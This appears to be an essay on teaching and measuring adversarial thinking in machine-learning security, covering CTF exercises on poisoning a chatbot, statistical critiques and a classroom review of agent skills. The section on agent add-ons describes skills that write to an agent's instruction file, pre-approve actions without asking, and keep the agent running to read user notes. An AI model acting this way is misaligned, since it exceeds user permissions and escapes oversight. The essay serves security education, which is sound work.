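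Seven of the study's 15 participants had taken a course in artificial intelligence, and only one of those seven had also taken cryptography. Both students who never considered an attacker had taken the AI course. This could easily be a coincidence, since two students picked at random from the 15 would both have taken it one time in five.

Optional courses also make the effect of teaching hard to judge. Students who choose a security course probably already care about the subject, so if they later notice more attacks than their classmates, the course may not be the reason. Employers do little to teach adversarial thinking, since the training they assigned to Mink's participants covered passwords and phishing but not attacks on models.

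### Security reviews of everyday things

Tadayoshi Kohno designed a course at the University of Washington partly to teach the habit of adversarial thinking. The student in Schneier's essay who collected her car by giving only her last name was taking this course. The UW Computer Security Research and Course Blog (2007) began as a place for the winter 2008 class to practise. According to the instructions in the blog's *Example Security Review #4*, the main goal was to get students to "constantly think about security when you read the news or hear about new products." Students had to contribute an article or a thoughtful comment in each of the ten weeks of lectures. An article could discuss a current event or review a product's security.

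Students posted security reviews of online tax filing, Hollywood awards ceremonies, tenants' rent drop boxes and urban chicken coops on the UW Computer Security Research and Course Blog. To review a rent box, a student might start with the asset, the cheques inside, then consider who walks past at night and whether a hand or a wire would fit through the slot. A memorised list of software flaws wouldn't help, so the student has to reason from what an attacker wants and can reach.

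Working out how to rob a rent box is good practice in adversarial thinking, but someone who can do it may not see how to poison a spam filter, which also requires knowing how models learn.

In January 2013, a University of Washington course asked students to write a security review and said that they would repeat the exercise later in the term, when they knew more. A teacher could compare the two reviews to see whether each student had improved. However, students who know they are writing a graded security review are already looking for attackers, so their reviews can't show whether they would do so unprompted.

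### Two exercises with a chatbot

In capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises, participants solve a security problem to reveal a hidden piece of text, the flag. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals about attacks on machine learning, then tried two new CTF exercises on 15 students.

The 12 professionals were found through a conference for women in cybersecurity and a website connecting students with alumni of their university. Five of them had encountered a security problem in a machine-learning project. Seven kept up with threats to machine learning, mostly through social media, blogs and online courses, and none mentioned CTF exercises as a source. Eight had worked with neural networks. When asked which attack on such a network was possible, five of the eight chose poisoning, two evasion and one reverse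 engineering.

Four participants thought that generative adversarial networks might have security problems, although only one had used them. Kakkad and colleagues suggest that even limited experience with a model can raise concern. A simpler explanation is that the word "adversarial" prompted the concern, since it had already led some of Mink's participants to confuse these networks with attacks.

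For the exercises, the researchers looked for "security or CTF enthusiasts" and paid them $50 each. Fourteen of the 15 had used a CTF platform before. They had 15 minutes for each exercise:

- In the beginners' exercise, they typed sentences about six categories of product into a program that retrained itself after each one. To get the flag, they had to raise its confidence above 80 percent in every category. Twelve of the 15 succeeded.
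- In the advanced exercise, a bakery's chatbot learned from its conversations with customers. Participants played a saboteur who had to make it mistake the shop's best-selling cookie for something else. Nobody succeeded.

Only the advanced exercise required an attack. The beginners' exercise taught that a user's input can become training data, which the attack depends on, but participants could finish it without thinking about anyone's harmful intentions. The failures in the advanced exercise are also hard to interpret, because participants may have lacked time, clear instructions or knowledge of machine learning. About half of them said that 15 minutes had been enough, although none had found the flag.

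Afterwards, more participants disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated, and more thought that CTF exercises could teach subjects such as machine learning. Participants' opinion of CTF exercises as a way to learn security fell slightly. These answers may help a teacher who wants students to enjoy a course, but they don't show that anyone learned to poison a model or prevent it from being poisoned.

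### The statistics behind the "expertise effect"

Kakkad and colleagues also report that, among the 12 professionals, those with a background in security or an education in privacy were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. They call this an "expertise effect", but the data do not support it.

The researchers compared six aspects of people's backgrounds with one answer, and counted any *p*-value below 0.05 as evidence of a link. With six tests, a false positive becomes much more likely. If background made no difference and the tests were independent, at least one would fall below 0.05 about a quarter of the time. A common correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests:

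0.05 / 6 ≈ 0.008.

Of the three links the researchers reported, only the one for privacy education, with a value of 0.001, would pass. But that value was miscalculated, and all six have a deeper problem.

The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which is suitable for small samples. With the table's row and column totals held fixed, it calculates the probability that chance would produce a table as unlikely as the observed one or more so. The formulas in the paper's appendix are incomplete because they give only the probability of the exact table observed, which can be small even when nothing unusual has happened. For example, a fair coin tossed 1,000 times has only a 2.5 percent chance of landing heads exactly 500 times, so the appendix's method would count that result as evidence that the coin was unfair, even though no other result is more likely.

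For security education, the full calculation is short. Seven of the 12 respondents had studied security, and there are 792 ways to choose seven people from 12. Of these, 28 would produce the observed table and another 29 would produce a less likely one, so

*p* = (28 + 29) / 792 = 0.07.

The table below gives the results of the same calculation for all six comparisons, using the counts in the appendix.

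| Background | Value reported | Probability of the exact table | *p*-value from the full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience in security | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.80 |
| Experience in machine learning | 0.101 | 0.101 | 1.00 |
| Experience in privacy | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.43 |
| Education in security | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Education in privacy | 0.001 | 0.177 | 0.73 |
| Education in machine learning | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.07 |

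None of the six *p*-values is below 0.05, let alone 0.008. The rows for privacy education and machine-learning education may also be swapped. The privacy row lists five people with that education, but the paper's summary of participants gives five as the number educated in machine learning. Correcting the labels would still not support the claim, because privacy education would then have a *p*-value of 0.07.

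Even the direction of the supposed effect is doubtful. Only one of the seven people who had studied security called it "extremely relevant" to machine learning, compared with three of the five who had not. Most of the seven chose "moderately relevant". The question was also about relevance, not concern about attacks.

The same error affects the finding that students' field of study was related to their preference for CTF exercises. The reported value is 0.006, but the full test gives about 0.07.

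A sample of 12 people is too small to reveal any but a very large effect of education, so these corrections don't show that education has no effect. The larger survey in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* remains better evidence of a link between training and concern.

### Judging add-ons for AI agents

The classroom activity by Wen and colleagues came closer to measuring judgement. Students reviewed three add-ons, or skills, in which the danger lay outside the scripts. One was the skill that saved reminders in the agent's own instruction file. Another let the agent tidy up files without asking permission each time, and told it to treat related actions as already approved. The third kept the agent running after the user had finished work, so it could keep reading the user's notes.

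An instructor taught the activity to two security classes in spring 2026. For each skill, students worked through the following steps:

1. They identified its parts and its purpose.
2. They read the script, instructions and settings to find what the agent would be allowed to do.
3. They described how this could harm the user.
4. They recommended approving the skill, requiring changes or rejecting it.
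5. They ran an automatic scanner, compared its finding with their own notes and revised the recommendation if necessary.
6. They discussed their decisions in small groups and then as a class.

Making students commit to a judgement before using the scanner was a good choice because it prevented them from copying the answer. Some later used the scanner's finding to question their first recommendation, while others only repeated the finding.

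The students already knew how to review code. When they found nothing wrong with a script, they tended to conclude that the whole skill was safe. The worksheet therefore also included a question about what would change if they sent the agent the same instructions once, as an ordinary request. This was meant to make them notice that an installed skill keeps its authority until somebody removes it.

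Among the 11 students who answered both surveys, average confidence rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 5 for applying the review method, and from 3.3 to 4.4 for deciding what should happen before installation. The written answers are more informative. Beforehand, seven of the 11 said they would rely partly on other people's judgement, such as reviews or the reputation of the source, and only one mentioned reading a skill's instructions. Afterwards, six said that a reviewer must check how the agent behaves as well as how the code runs. One wrote that "the code can be completely harmless while the skill instructions define dangerous behavior".

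That student had clearly understood the lesson. But the activity had just presented three examples of this problem, so the answer can't show whether the student would spot a different problem a month later.

The students' worksheets contained better evidence because they recorded each student's recommendation before and after the scanner, but the researchers did not collect them as data. Even the worksheets would have been incomplete evidence, because each of the three skills had a flaw that a change could fix. A student could have had a perfect score by writing "require changes" every time without reading anything.

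### Confidence and skill

Wen and colleagues report that industrial developers surveyed by Espinha Gasiba and colleagues (2021) showed optimism bias, overrating their own security awareness. Wen's students may have done the same. Before the activity, the item they felt most confident about was deciding what should happen before someone installs or uses a skill, though most would not have thought then to read the skill's instructions. Their confidence probably came from reviewing ordinary code.

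A rise in confidence could therefore mean that students have become more skilled, more optimistic or both. Confidence can also fall while skill improves. Suppose a student rates her ability to secure an email assistant at 4 out of 5, then learns about prompt injection and lowers the rating to 3. She is now better at the task, but her lower rating would count against the course.

In *AI Security Literacy*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) use surveys of American adults to argue that reported knowledge is not evidence of protection. Seventy-one percent of respondents said they knew how to protect themselves from online scams, but 20.8 percent had lost money to one. The argument is reasonable, but these figures don't prove it. The people who lost money could all belong to the 29 percent who did not claim this knowledge, or they may have learned from the loss. To compare confidence with skill,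 researchers have to measure both in the same people.

Interest is even weaker evidence. It may lead a student to take another course, which could be valuable, but a person can be fascinated by attacks on models without being able to recognise one.

### Ways to measure judgement

Researchers have several alternatives to asking people how confident they feel.

| Method | What students do | Main advantage | Main weakness |
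|---|---|---|---|
| Concept inventory | Answer multiple-choice questions whose wrong options reflect common misunderstandings | Quick to mark, and the same for everyone | Students can know the right answer and not use it |
| Scored threat model | Describe the assets, attackers, access and defences of a system | Shows how they reason | Markers may disagree, and long answers may look better than good ones |
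| Planted flaws | Review a system in which the researchers have hidden known flaws | Shows what they notice | Covers only the flaws that the researchers thought of |
| Build-it, break-it, fix-it contest | Build a program, attack other teams' programs and repair their own | Includes real opponents | Scores depend on who else takes part |

Jensen and colleagues list several concept inventories for cybersecurity and secure programming. A version for machine learning could draw on mistakes reported in the interview studies. One question might ask how to hinder a paying customer who is copying a model through its public interface. The wrong answers could include encrypting the model file and requiring stronger passwords, neither of which would affect the customer's access.

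Scored threat models show more about a student's reasoning, but they need clear marking rules. The raters in the Farsight experiment barely agreed on how severe or likely a harm was. Markers would probably agree more often on factual questions, such as whether the student identified everyone who can submit an input.

Planted flaws test whether students notice a problem without a question pointing to it. The test must also include safe examples, or it will reward indiscriminate suspicion. Suppose a student reviews ten dangerous skills and ten safe ones. Before a course, she flags five of the dangerous skills and one of the safe ones. Afterwards she flags nine dangerous and five safe. She has found four more flaws, but the difference between her two rates is the same:

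0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 before, and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 after.

By this measure, the course made her more suspicious without making her better at telling danger from safety. That might still be useful if a missed flaw would be disastrous and a false alarm wasted only a few minutes. But it could seriously burden a team that has to review hundreds of skills.

For machine learning, a good test should also show whether students can judge a defence. Yocam and colleagues propose that schools use levels of AI security literacy that a teacher can assess from a learner's behaviour. At the highest technical level, the learner tests a defence with an adaptive attack and reports which attack produced the result.

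A small experiment shows why the choice of attack matters. Image classifiers were right 79.3 percent of the time on ordinary images. When an attacker made tiny changes to the images in a single step, accuracy fell to 19.7 percent. When the attacker refined changes of the same maximum size over ten steps, it fell to 8.1 percent. A student who stopped after the single-step attack would report an accuracy more than twice as high as the one under the ten-step attack. An examiner could give students such a classifier and score whether they looked for a stronger attack before reporting a figure.

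Yocam and colleagues have built a teaching platform in which learners attack a model, defend it and then face an attack adapted to their defence. They have not yet collected data from learners, and they describe their framework as unvalidated.

### Testing whether the skill lasts

A convincing study would have to show that people still think about attackers months after training, on a different kind of system and without being reminded. Researchers could begin by randomly assigning machine-learning students to a course in adversarial thinking or an equally long course in ordinary software testing. Random assignment would prevent students who are already interested in security from choosing the security course. Comparing the two groups would show whether any improvement came from studying attackers or just from spending more time looking for faults.

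Both groups would review a system with planted flaws before and after their course. Six months later, they would receive what looked like a routine programming job. If the course had used email assistants, the job might be to add a feature to a model that approves loans. The instructions would not mention security, but the obvious way to build the feature would let applicants influence the training data. The researchers would record whether each person noticed this. Outside specialists would attack the finished systems without knowing which course each person had taken.

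Half of each group could also receive a note that applicants sometimes lie to get loans. If the trained students did better only with the note, the course would have taught them to reason about attackers but not to look for them. Jensen and Tahaei's studies hint at this difference, but they used different students and tasks.

The study would need many more participants than the exercises described so far. Suppose 30 percent of the comparison group would notice the problem without a note, and the researchers want to detect an increase to 50 percent. For an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect of that size at the usual threshold, the number of people needed in each group is about

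(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90.

The study would therefore need 180 people who do the later job without the note, and another 180 who receive it if the researchers want an equally reliable answer about that group. If half of the students dropped out before the follow-up, the researchers would have to start with about 720 for both groups. They could share the work between several universities, but would then have to allow for differences between teachers.

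Wen and colleagues plan a larger study that collects the worksheets and tests students on skills they have not seen before. This would measure judgement directly and could show whether students can apply the lesson to a new example. However, the test would still take place in a security class, where students expect to find something wrong.
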